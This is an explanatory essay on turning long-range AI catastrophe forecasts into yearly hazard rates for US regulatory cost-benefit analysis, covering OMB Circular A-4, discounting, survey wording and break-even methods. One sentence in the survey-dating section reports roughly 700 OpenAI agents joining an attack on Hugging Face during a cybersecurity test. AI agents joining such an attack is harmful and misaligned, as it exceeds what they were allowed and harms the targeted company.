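# Converting long-range AI catastrophe forecasts into annual hazard rates for regulatory analysis

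## What long-range forecasts say and what a regulatory analysis needs

Forecasts of AI catastrophe usually give one probability with a distant end date, such as a 5 percent chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100. A US federal agency weighs the benefits of a proposed rule against its costs in a regulatory impact analysis, which lists them year by year, often for ten to thirty years. To count preventing a catastrophe as a benefit, the agency needs an expected loss for each year, and a single probability through 2100 does not determine any of these losses. The agency also needs the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

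Suppose, for illustration, that an agency accepts the 5 percent figure, puts the loss from a catastrophe at $10 trillion, and is considering a rule that would cut the risk by a tenth. Before any discounting, the rule's expected benefit between now and 2100 is roughly $50 billion (5 percent of $10 trillion, times a tenth). But the agency counts benefits only through 2046. The forecast is consistent with nearly all the risk falling before that cutoff, which would let the agency claim nearly all of the $50 billion, or nearly all of it falling afterward, which would let it claim almost nothing.

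### Why yearly chances do not simply add

Statisticians who study how long patients live, or how long machines run, already have a vocabulary for this. The cumulative probability, P(t), is the chance that the event happens at least once between the start date and time t. Survival, S(t), is one minus that. The word comes from medicine, but here it means only that no catastrophe has occurred so far. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per year given survival up to that point, and its running total from the start date is the cumulative hazard, H(t). Two equations tie these together:

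S(t) = exp(−H(t))

P(t) = 1 − exp(−H(t))

A three-year example with deliberately large numbers illustrates the equations. Suppose the chance of the event, given that it has not already happened, is 10 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third.

| Year | Chance in the year, if no event so far | Chance of reaching the year without the event | Chance that the event comes in this year | Addition to cumulative hazard |
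|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10.0% | 0.105 |
| 2 | 20% | 90% | 18.0% | 0.223 |
| 3 | 30% | 72% | 21.6% | 0.357 |
| Total | | | 49.6% | 0.685 |

The total probability over the three years is 49.6 percent, not the 60 percent given by adding 10, 20 and 30. The third year's 30 percent applies only in the 72 percent of cases where the first two years passed without a catastrophe, so it contributes 21.6 points. The entries in the last column can be added. They sum to 0.685, and 1 − exp(−0.685) is also 49.6 percent.

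The entries in the last column are slightly larger than the yearly chances because the hazard rate applies at every moment of the year. If the first year's rate of 0.105 is split into twelve monthly chances of 0.105/12 each, the chance of getting through all twelve months is 89.96 percent. With shorter and shorter intervals, that chance approaches 90 percent, which is exp(−0.105). A rate of 0.105 per year is therefore equivalent to a 10 percent chance over the year. If q is the chance over one year and h is the rate during it, then q = 1 − exp(−h) and h = −ln(1 − q).

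The difference between a probability and a cumulative hazard hardly matters when the numbers are small. Three years at 0.1 percent each add to 0.3 percent, and the correct cumulative probability is 0.2997 percent. A 5 percent forecast corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.95), or 0.0513, only 2.6 percent more than 0.05. The difference matters a great deal for high forecasts. A 50 percent forecast corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.693, so an analyst who divided 50 percent by the number of years would understate the average hazard rate by more than a quarter.

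Hazards are also easier to work with than probabilities, even where the numbers are small. They add across years, and a rule that cuts the hazard rate by 10 percent in every year multiplies H by 0.9. Neither is exactly true of probabilities.

A forecast to 2100 fixes only the total area under the hazard curve, which plots the hazard rate against calendar year. Any non-negative curve with an area of 0.0513 fits a 5 percent forecast. The analysis depends on the area between 2027 and 2046, which determines the period probability, the chance that the event happens within the years the agency counts.

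### Circular A-4 and its present status

Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires agencies to fully assess the benefits and costs of any rule whose annual effect on the economy reaches $100 million. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews significant rules before agencies publish them, gives guidance on how to develop that analysis in Circular A-4 (OMB, 2023).

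OMB issued Circular A-4 in September 2003 and superseded it in November 2023 with a revision whose default discount rate was 2 percent. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order of January 31, directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text, and OMB did so by memorandum on February 12. Writers who date the rescission to January 2025 are using the date of the order. Nothing appears to have replaced the 2003 text since. The White House's list of OMB memoranda has no later entry on the circular up to June 24, 2026, and no replacement had come to light by early October 2026.

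The 2003 text of A-4 takes its 7 percent discount rate from a second circular, A-94, which OMB had also revised in November 2023. OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, revoked that revision in April 2025 and restored the 1992 version. OMB still updates an appendix to A-94 every year, but Vought (2026), in *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, states that the appendix rates do not apply to regulatory analysis. They are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building. The 2026 appendix gives a real interest rate of 2.0 percent for twenty-year terms, which an analyst could mistake for the rate to use in a twenty-year regulatory analysis.

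### What the 2003 text asks for

OMB tells agencies that the analysis should cover a period long enough to include all the important benefits and costs likely to result from the rule, but it does not specify a number of years.

Agencies should report net benefits at two real discount rates, 3 percent and 7 percent. The lower rate approximates how consumers trade present for future consumption, and OMB took it from the long-run real return on government debt. The higher rate approximates the average pre-tax return on private capital, and it suits rules whose costs mainly displace investment. Cordes (2026) reports in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that OMB lowered its default rate from 10 percent to 7 percent in 1992. Cordes, an economist who was one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, thought a default below 7 percent was justified but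 found the draft's 1.7 percent too low and too precise. He suggested something like 3 percent, with 2 and 4 or 5 percent as alternatives.

The choice of discount rate greatly affects how much a future catastrophe counts. A dollar of loss at the end of 2046 counts for 55 cents today at 3 percent and 26 cents at 7 percent. A dollar of loss at the end of 2100 counts for 11 cents at 3 percent and less than one cent at 7 percent. Under a flat 2 percent, the default in the rescinded revision, the figures would be 67 cents for 2046 and 23 cents for 2100. The return to the 2003 text therefore at least halved the weight of a catastrophe at the end of the century.

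If a rule has important benefits or costs for future generations, OMB's circular allows an agency to add a sensitivity analysis at a lower but positive discount rate, and cites estimates of between 1 and 3 percent. The agency must still report the results at 3 and 7 percent. An AI catastrophe in 2035 might or might not qualify, because it falls inside an ordinary analysis period but many of the people who would live with its consequences are not born yet.

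Under the circular, larger rules need a more thorough analysis of uncertainty. If a rule's annual economic effects reach $1 billion, the agency should present a formal quantitative analysis with probability distributions for the benefits and costs, not just a best guess and a range. Where data are lacking, OMB accepts expert judgment, gathered for instance by the Delphi method (repeated anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's answers and may revise their own), so agencies can use expert forecasts of AI catastrophe. Even quite modest hazard rates can trigger the requirement for a formal analysis. If a catastrophe would cause a $10 trillion loss and a rule reduces the risk by a tenth, the expected benefit exceeds $1 billion in any year in which the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1 percent.

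The circular also provides for benefits that an agency cannot quantify. In a threshold or break-even analysis, the agency asks how small those benefits could be before the rule's net benefits fell to zero. An agency can use the same method to find the break-even hazard rate. If a rule costs $500 million a year, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the rule cuts the hazard rate by a tenth, the rule breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is about 0.05 percent a year, or one in 2,000. The Transportation Security Administration has used break-even analysis for years because nobody can give it a trustworthy probability of a terrorist attack. For its 2020 rule on security training for surface transport workers, it calculated how many attacks the training would have to prevent to cover its cost.

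Cordes notes that the 2003 text directs agencies to focus on benefits and costs to citizens and residents of the United States and to report effects abroad separately. The dollar figure in the main table should therefore include only the American loss, even though most victims of a global catastrophe would be elsewhere.

### How many years agencies count

Since the circular sets no number, agencies choose one, and their choices vary with the subject:

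- The Transportation Security Administration used ten years for the training rule.
- The Food and Drug Administration used twenty for its 2024 rule on tests that laboratories develop in-house, which a federal court struck down the following year.
- The Department of Energy, in its efficiency standards for appliances, counts the products that people buy over thirty years and follows them until they wear out.
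- The Environmental Protection Agency used 35 years for its 2024 rule on lead in drinking water. For its rule of the same year on PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, it used 82, because the illnesses in question develop over a lifetime.

Twenty years is therefore a convention, in the middle of the range that agencies use. An advocate of strict AI rules could fairly object that it leaves out most of the period covered by a forecast to 2100, and that the principle of counting all important benefits favors a longer period. The drinking water analysis shows that an agency can count effects over 82 years if it has a reason. In that case, the agency could expect pipes, doses and diseases to behave in 2080 much as they do now. But it is hard to believe that a rule written for the AI systems of 2026 would still remove a tenth of the danger in 2080, or that later governments would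 have left it unchanged. A shorter period allows for that doubt and keeps the analysis from depending on the years forecasters know least about.

The length of the analysis period matters even when agencies report annualized figures (a constant yearly amount with the same present value as the actual stream), which look comparable across periods. A ten-year analysis gives a lower annualized benefit than a thirty-year one if the hazard rises over time, and a higher one if it falls.

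### The benefit formula

In words, the benefit of a rule is the sum, over the years of the analysis period, of the chance of catastrophe in that year given none before, times the chance of having got that far without one, times the proportion of the hazard that the rule removes, times the loss, with each year's product discounted to the present. In symbols:

B = Σ qₜ × Sₜ₋₁ × r × L / (1 + d)ᵗ, summed from t = 1 to T

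In this formula, qₜ is the chance of catastrophe in year t given survival to the start of that year, Sₜ₋₁ is the chance of surviving to the end of the previous year, r is the proportional reduction, L is the loss, d is the discount rate and T is the number of years. The fourth column of the three-year table gives qₜ × Sₜ₋₁.

The formula slightly overstates a rule's benefit because it ignores the fact that preventing a catastrophe in 2030 leaves the world exposed to one in 2031. In the three-year example, where the hazards are enormous, a 10 percent cut in each yearly chance lowers the cumulative probability from 49.6 to 45.5 percent, a reduction of 4.1 points, while the formula gives 5.0. For a 5 percent cumulative probability, the overstatement is at most a little over 2 percent, far smaller than any other uncertainty in the calculation. Analysts who work with high forecasts should instead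 calculate the cumulative probability with and without the rule and take the difference.

One hypothetical case will serve to compare the methods of conversion. Its inputs are:

- a cumulative probability of 5 percent from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100, which is 74 years
- an analysis period of 2027 to 2046, which is twenty years
- a loss of $10 trillion if the catastrophe occurs
- a rule that cuts the hazard by 10 percent in every year
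- the first event only, so that no further losses follow once a catastrophe has happened
- discounting at 3 and 7 percent, with each year's loss falling at the end of the year.

None of these is an estimate. The loss in particular is smaller than what many forecasters have in mind. It equals about a third of one year's US output, or about 770,000 deaths at the roughly $13 million that agencies assign to a statistical life. At the same value per life, the death of everyone in the United States would be a loss more than 400 times as large. The low figure does not distort the comparison, because the benefit is proportional to the loss. A reader who prefers $100 trillion can multiply every result by ten.

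An analyst can't take that shortcut with the hazard curve, because moving risk from one year to another changes its discount factor. A given chance of catastrophe in 2027 counts 1.75 times as much as the same chance in 2046 at a 3 percent discount rate, and 3.6 times as much at 7 percent. Moving risk past the end of 2046 removes it from the sum.

### Whether any such rule exists

As of early October 2026, no federal regulation requires developers of the most capable AI systems to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and no agency appears to have a public proposal for one. The nearest precedent is a September 2024 Commerce Department proposal that would have required developers to report large training runs and safety test results to the government. It was not yet final when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. OMB's recent memoranda on AI cover how agencies use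 and buy it.

The exercise is therefore prospective, and an agency that took it up now would face requirements that a benefit estimate alone cannot satisfy. The order that reinstated the 2003 circular also requires an agency proposing a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. The order exempts regulations issued with respect to a national security or homeland security function, and that exemption might well cover a rule on AI catastrophe.

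## Recording what each survey actually asked

An analyst can derive the annual probability of catastrophe that the benefit formula needs only after establishing what a forecast covers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes three researchers on the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave more than 10 percent within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 percent with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if no regulation or coordinated slowdown comes first. An analyst would have to assume a time horizon to convert Irving's figure into an annual rate. Williams's figure is conditional on a scenario that he may or may not think likely.

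For each forecast, the analyst should record the date it was made, the time horizon, the event, any conditions, who answered, and whether the figure is a mean or a median.

### The main surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The group ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the main results.

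The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel consists of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) presents a Delphi study of 272 experts by the MIT AI Risk Initiative and the research group MIT FutureTech. The smallest survey in the table went to attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of work on AI risk and other threats to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to have their answers published.

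| Survey and date asked | Who answered | Event | Horizon | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Experts; superforecasters; public | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | None | Medians 62%; 70%; 35% |
| Same | Experts | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Medians 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
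| Same | Experts | Same | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | Medians 1%; 5%; 10% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, late 2025 | 272 experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilizational scale, for each of 24 risks | 2030 | Business as usual | Above 10% for 18 risks |
| Same | Same | Same | 2030 | Cost-effective mitigation | Means above 10% for 5 risks, above 5% for all 24 |
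| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 leaders in the field | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity, from any cause | Before 2100 | None | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI advances | None | None | Median 5% |
| Same | 655 AI researchers | Same | 100 years | None | Median 5% |
| Same | 661 AI researchers | Same outcome, from inability to control AI | None | None | Median 10% |
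| Same | 2,704 AI researchers | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | None | AI that outperforms humans at every task will exist | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024, as given by Portfolio | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI advances | None | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The question behind the summit's 25 percent did not mention AI, though readers probably often mistake the figure for an AI forecast because most of the respondents work on AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Whether a question covers all causes or only AI can affect the estimate. In LEAP's rapid-progress scenario, the median expert gave a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10 percent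 chance of one caused by AI.

The summit's organizers acknowledge that most of their respondents had already concluded that these risks deserve special attention. AI Impacts surveys a much broader group, researchers who have published at six leading AI venues, though only about 10 percent of those it contacted in 2024 replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the 2023 result was not caused by worried researchers replying more often, because respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is fairly good evidence against a large bias. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, according to Portfolio, because they publish less than they used to.

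Using the mean instead of the median can nearly double the result. In the 2024 survey, the median was 10 percent, but the mean was 18.3 percent because a quarter of respondents gave 25 percent or more. For a $10 trillion loss and a rule that removes a tenth of the risk, the undiscounted benefit over all future years is $183 billion using the mean and $100 billion using the median.

A survey's median can jump when opinion has barely changed, because people answer in round numbers. AI Impacts' median rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent, across the three extinction questions combined, rose only from about 47 to 51 percent. That small shift was enough to move the median from one popular answer to the next. An analyst who relied on the median would double the estimated benefits of every AI rule.

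A survey's date matters because opinions can change before the results are published, and later events can make the answers outdated. AI Impacts' latest answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. LEAP's ninth wave closed on June 10, 2026. The following month, roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Forecasters might answer differently now.

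### Matching the event to the loss

LEAP's median expert gave a 62 percent chance of a harmful AI event by 2050, but only a 5 percent chance, even if AI progress is rapid, of AI killing a tenth of humanity by then. The same panel gave both answers in the same weeks. The answers differ because the first event requires 50 deaths and the second around 800 million.

Each probability should therefore be paired with the loss from the event it describes. An analyst who applied the 62 percent to the hypothetical $10 trillion loss would credit the rule with $620 billion, but the event in the question could be far smaller. If it caused fifty deaths, valued at $13 million each, the loss would be $650 million and the rule's expected benefit would be about $40 million. If it instead caused exactly $100 billion in damage, the expected benefit would be $6.2 billion. Either loss would satisfy the question,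 though they differ by a factor of about 150, and the forecast does not give a separate probability for each.

At the other extreme, the death of a tenth of the US population would be a loss of more than $400 trillion by the same method. Disempowerment is even harder to price, because the value of a statistical life doesn't apply to an outcome in which everybody survives. AI Impacts says it does not know how much of its respondents' probability falls on literal extinction. One summit respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which the respondent thought might not make the future bad.

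The MIT study poses a different problem because its 24 risks overlap. For example, a cyberattack that depended on dangerous new AI capabilities could count under both headings. If all 24 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 5 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent. If they overlapped completely, the chance would be no more than the largest single probability. The study does not show where in that range the total lies. Some of its risks, such as inequality and unemployment, also build up gradually, whereas a hazard rate describes an event that happens at a specific time.

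MIT Sloan explains that the study's researchers chose a five-year horizon so that experts could make grounded assessments and still capture emerging risks. An agency could use such a forecast for the first few years of its analysis period without assuming anything about the rest of the century, but it would need another estimate for 2031 to 2046.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

LEAP's mass-death forecasts in the table depend on how fast AI progresses by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. To get a single forecast, the analyst must average the figures for all scenarios, including any in between, weighted by each scenario's probability.

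An earlier LEAP report originally presented 23 percent as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress by 2030. According to a reader's comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the institute corrected the report after criticism. The average expert had expected 23 percent of panelists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. That is a forecast of how opinion will divide, and an expert could make it while being almost certain that the rapid scenario won't happen. The 23 percent therefore can't serve as the weight on rapid progress in a calculation such as 0.23 × 10 + 0.77 × 2, which assigns the remaining 77 percent to slow progress and gives a chance of catastrophe by 2100 of about 3.8 percent.

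LEAP's dates for the smaller event are also conditional. Assuming the event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2031. Quoting "50 percent by 2035" without the condition overstates the danger. If the condition means an event by 2050, to which experts gave a 62 percent chance, their unconditional figures would be roughly 31 percent by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031.

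AI Impacts asked respondents about the long-run effects of advanced AI on the assumption that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers will exist at some point. The 5 percent median is therefore a forecast of the risk if such machines arrive. To get an unconditional forecast, the analyst must also consider the chance that they never arrive, or arrive after the analysis period.

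### Whether respondents take the date into account

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents one of three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Two of the questions were about the chance that AI advances would cause such an outcome, one with no time limit and the other "within the next 100 years." The median answer to both was 5 percent.

Respondents may have thought that nearly all the risk falls before 2123. Someone who expects very capable AI within a few decades, and who thinks humanity will either lose control of it early or learn to manage it, would have little reason to add much for later years. If they did think this, an analyst can treat the open-ended 5 percent as a forecast with a 100-year horizon, and perhaps a shorter one.

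The other possibility is that respondents ignored the date. They may have had a general sense that the risk was small but serious, and answered 5 percent to express it. They might then have given the same answer for the next 20 years. In that case, the survey doesn't establish which horizon to use in the conversion. A cumulative hazard of 0.0513 averages 0.05 percent a year over a century and 0.26 percent a year over twenty years, so the choice of horizon changes the average hazard rate by a factor of five.

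Grace and colleagues found that 47 percent of respondents asked the open-ended question gave at least a 10 percent chance, against 41 percent of those asked the 100-year question. With samples of 1,321 and 655, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The 100-year limit lowered answers somewhat, as expected, but the medians were too coarse to show this.

But the answers to the remaining question give reason to doubt that respondents paid close attention to scope. That question asked about extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control advanced AI, which is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, yet its median was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the broader one. Different people answered each question, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but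 as a group they responded more to a vivid description of the cause than to a time limit.

Forecasters do distinguish between dates when they see several together. LEAP's medians in the rapid scenario rise from 1 percent by 2030 to 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100, and answers in the institute's 2022 tournament rose similarly. But listing dates together strongly encourages respondents to give larger numbers for later ones. Even so, one tournament participant later complained that teammates had given an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

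The most likely explanation of the AI Impacts result is that many respondents expect the danger this century and that many would have given a similar answer for another horizon. An analyst can reasonably use the 100-year answer with its stated horizon, which for the 2023 survey runs to 2123, not 2100. The analyst should not assign a horizon to the open-ended answer, because the question didn't state one. That answer is still useful as a check, because the chance over all time must be at least as large as the chance within a century.

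### How wording changes the answer

A much larger effect appeared in an experiment with members of the public, run alongside the 2022 tournament. Participants who were asked for a percentage gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the risk of human extinction. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X." Their median was about 1 in 15 million.

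The second answer is smaller by a factor of 750,000. In the hypothetical case, the rule's undiscounted benefit would fall from $50 billion to about $67,000.

The researchers changed the examples and the answer format together, so the result does not show which change mattered more. It also does not show that the lower answer is better. A percentage box may lead people toward whole numbers between 0 and 100, but an example about lightning deaths may lead them just as strongly toward tiny fractions. Many people probably have no settled probability of extinction in mind and construct one from cues in the question.

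It is less clear whether AI researchers do the same. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5 percent when they meant a tiny probability. Someone whose real estimate is one in a million, but who feels obliged to give a whole number, would more naturally write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10 or 50 percent, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny probability. And if the format had inflated the answers, people who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower numbers than people who had not, but their numbers were similar or somewhat higher. These are good reasons to reject the idea that the format inflated experts' answers by a factor of 750,000. They do not rule out a factor of two or five, which would still be enough to decide whether many rules pass a cost-benefit test.

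Subtler cues, such as background reading, can affect experts too. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5 percent. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent. They may have agreed with the earlier forecasters for good reasons, or the list may have drawn them toward its most common number. The record for each survey should include what respondents read before they answered. If each survey showed its respondents the previous survey's results, similar medians provide less independent confirmation than they seem to.

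### Safeguards already in the forecast

Under OMB's circular, agencies measure a rule's benefits against a baseline, their best assessment of the world without the rule. Forecasters usually describe the world they expect, including whatever governments and companies will do to make AI safer. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 10 percent. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that Ord allowed for significant efforts to reduce the risk, and argues that without them the figure would probably be far higher.

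LEAP's respondents also expected governments to act. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75 percent chance by 2034. Some forecasters wrote that smaller disasters might prompt protective mandates before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A forecast based on this reasoning already includes part of the effect an agency wants to credit to its rule.

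For small probabilities, the correction is simple. Let F be the forecast, s the chance that forecasters gave to the rule's adoption, and r the share of the hazard that it removes. If everything else would be the same with or without the rule, the no-rule probability N is approximately:

N = F / (1 − s × r)

The hypothetical rule removes a tenth of the hazard. If forecasters who said 5 percent gave it an even chance of adoption, the no-rule figure is 5.3 percent, and if they were certain it would be adopted, the figure is still only 5.6 percent. The correction is larger for rules that remove more of the hazard. For a licensing system that would halve it, the no-rule figure is 6.7 percent if forecasters gave adoption an even chance and 10 percent if they were certain of it.

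An analyst could also overcorrect by starting from a risk estimate that assumes no safety work. The baseline excludes the agency's own rule, but it includes safety research, company policies and foreign regulation that would happen anyway. McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that with no alignment work the chance might be 90 percent or higher. An agency that used the higher figure as its baseline would credit its rule with risk reductions that came from other people's precautions.

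The MIT study's questions come closest to what an agency needs to know. According to MIT Sloan, organizations and governments continue on their current paths in the business-as-usual scenario and make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks in the mitigation scenario. The number of risks that experts gave more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 under business as usual to five with mitigation. That drop reflects many measures at once, so an agency can't derive the value of r for a single rule from it. But business as usual is a fair approximation of a world without new regulation, at least as the experts saw it in late 2025.

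### Whether these numbers should inform policy at all

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for policymakers to use. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car accident from the frequency of past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction and no other event is similar enough to use instead. Forecasters also have no well-tested theory from which to derive a probability. They must rely on personal judgment, which in Narayanan and Kapoor's view looks more precise than it is when written as a number. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions adds little assurance, because someone who says 1 percent when the truth is one in a million will score about as well as a perfect forecaster until there are a great many such events to check. They also argue that governments owe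 people a justification for costly restrictions, and that a guess reasonable people can reject does not provide one.

The wording experiment and the mismatch between AI Impacts' questions support them. AI Impacts calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that need more dedicated analysis.

It replies that policy cannot avoid guesses. A government deciding whether to regulate AI acts on some view of the danger, and the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. This seems right. An agency that leaves catastrophe out of its benefit estimate in effect sets the risk at zero, which no survey in the table supports. But while this is a good reason to ask experts, it does not justify treating 5 percent as a measured accident rate.

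Break-even analysis lets the agency use the forecasts without trusting any one of them. If the hypothetical rule costs $5 million a year, it breaks even at a hazard rate of one in 200,000 a year, or a cumulative probability of slightly less than 0.04 percent over 74 years. Every figure in the table is higher, and nearly all of them would still support the rule if the forecasts were ten times too high.

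At a cost of $500 million a year, the break-even rate of 0.05 percent amounts to a 3.6 percent chance by 2100 if the hazard never changes. LEAP's median expert gave a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The case for the rule at that cost depends on which scenario the agency believes and how much it trusts answers that a different question might have halved or doubled, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a strong one here.

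## Spreading one probability evenly over the years

When a forecast gives one probability and one end date, the simplest way to get yearly figures is to assume a constant hazard rate. That rate is then the only unknown, and the forecast determines it.

### The constant-hazard formula

If the hazard rate is h in every year, the cumulative hazard after T years is h × T, and the cumulative probability is p = 1 − exp(−hT). Solving for h gives:

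h = −ln(1 − p) / T

In the running example, p is 0.05 and T is 74 years. Dividing the cumulative hazard of 0.0513 by 74 gives a hazard rate of about 0.069 percent a year. Twenty years at that rate give a cumulative hazard of 0.0139, or a period probability of 1.38 percent. An analyst can also convert between periods without calculating h. The chance of an event within t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T), which here is 1 − 0.95^(20/74), again 1.38 percent.

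Of the forecast's five percentage points, then, about 1.4 fall within the analysis period and 3.6 fall after it.

Health economists use these formulas routinely, because clinical studies report risks over periods of different lengths and models run in equal time steps. *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a protocol for a study of delayed cancer care in Belgium, gives the conversion in both directions. *Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries*, a review of research on tooth decay in children, uses the direct version and states the assumptions that the hazard is constant, events are independent, and the process is memoryless, meaning the past doesn't affect what happens next. For AI, this means that if the world reaches 2045 without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the following year is the same as it was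 in 2027, whatever AI systems can do by then.

### What goes wrong when an analyst divides by the number of years

Dividing 5 percent by 74 gives 0.068 percent a year, which is accurate enough for the running example. The relative error grows with the forecast probability but does not depend on the number of years covered.

| Cumulative probability | Cumulative hazard | How far division understates the hazard rate |
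|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 5% |
| 25% | 0.288 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 28% |
| 62% | 0.968 | 36% |
| 90% | 2.303 | 61% |

The LEAP experts' median forecast is a 62 percent chance of a harmful AI event by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the answers in mid-2026, so the forecast covers about 24.5 years. Dividing −ln(1 − 0.62), or 0.968, by 24.5 gives a constant hazard rate of 0.0395 per year, which is a 3.9 percent chance in each year that begins without an event. Dividing 62 percent by 24.5 would understate the annual chance at 2.5 percent.

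An analyst can catch the mistake by compounding the annual chance over all 24.5 years. A 3.9 percent annual chance compounds to the original 62 percent, while a 2.5 percent annual chance compounds to only 47 percent.

The 2.5 percent is correct as the average chance, seen from 2026, that the first event will come in any particular year. An analyst could assume that this chance is the same in every year up to 2050, but the hazard rate would then have to rise from 2.5 percent at the start to 6.2 percent in 2050, because the same 2.5 points would be divided by a shrinking probability that nothing has happened yet. "Spreading the risk evenly" can therefore mean a constant hazard rate or an equal chance of the first event in each year. The two are nearly identical for a 5 percent forecast but quite different for a 62 percent one.

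### Events that can happen more than once

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, note that anyone who estimates the value of preventing a catastrophe must consider whether it can happen only once or repeatedly. Human extinction is terminal because no further losses can follow it. The running example also treats its $10 trillion catastrophe as terminal by counting only the first occurrence. An AI-driven accident that kills 50 people is recurring because another could happen the following year.

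For a recurring event, the expected number of events differs from the chance of at least one. At a constant hazard rate of 0.0395, the expected number over twenty years is 20 × 0.0395, or 0.79, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.79), or 55 percent. The expected number is higher because some twenty-year periods would contain more than one event. When events are frequent, the chance of at least one is close to 100 percent and barely changes as the expected number grows. Martin and Pindyck assume that major floods arrive at a rate of 0.17 a year, which gives 3.4 expected floods in twenty years and a 97 percent chance of at least one. If the rate doubled, the expected number would double, but the chance of at least one could rise by only three percentage points.

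The benefit formula given earlier multiplies each year's chance of an event by the chance of having reached that year without one. That is right for a terminal event. For a recurring event, every occurrence causes a loss, so the analyst should drop the survival term and use the hazard rate itself:

B = Σ hₜ × r × L / (1 + d)ᵗ, summed from t = 1 to T

The choice matters a good deal for the 62 percent forecast. A rule that cuts the hazard rate by a tenth prevents an average of 0.079 events over twenty years. Martin and Pindyck treat partial prevention the same way, dividing catastrophes into those a policy prevents and those that still occur. If the agency counts only the first event, the rule lowers the chance of one from 54.6 to 50.9 percent, a gain of 3.7 points. The first-event figure is less than half as large because it leaves out the prevention of a second event, and because when the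 rule prevents what would have been the first event, a later one often takes its place.

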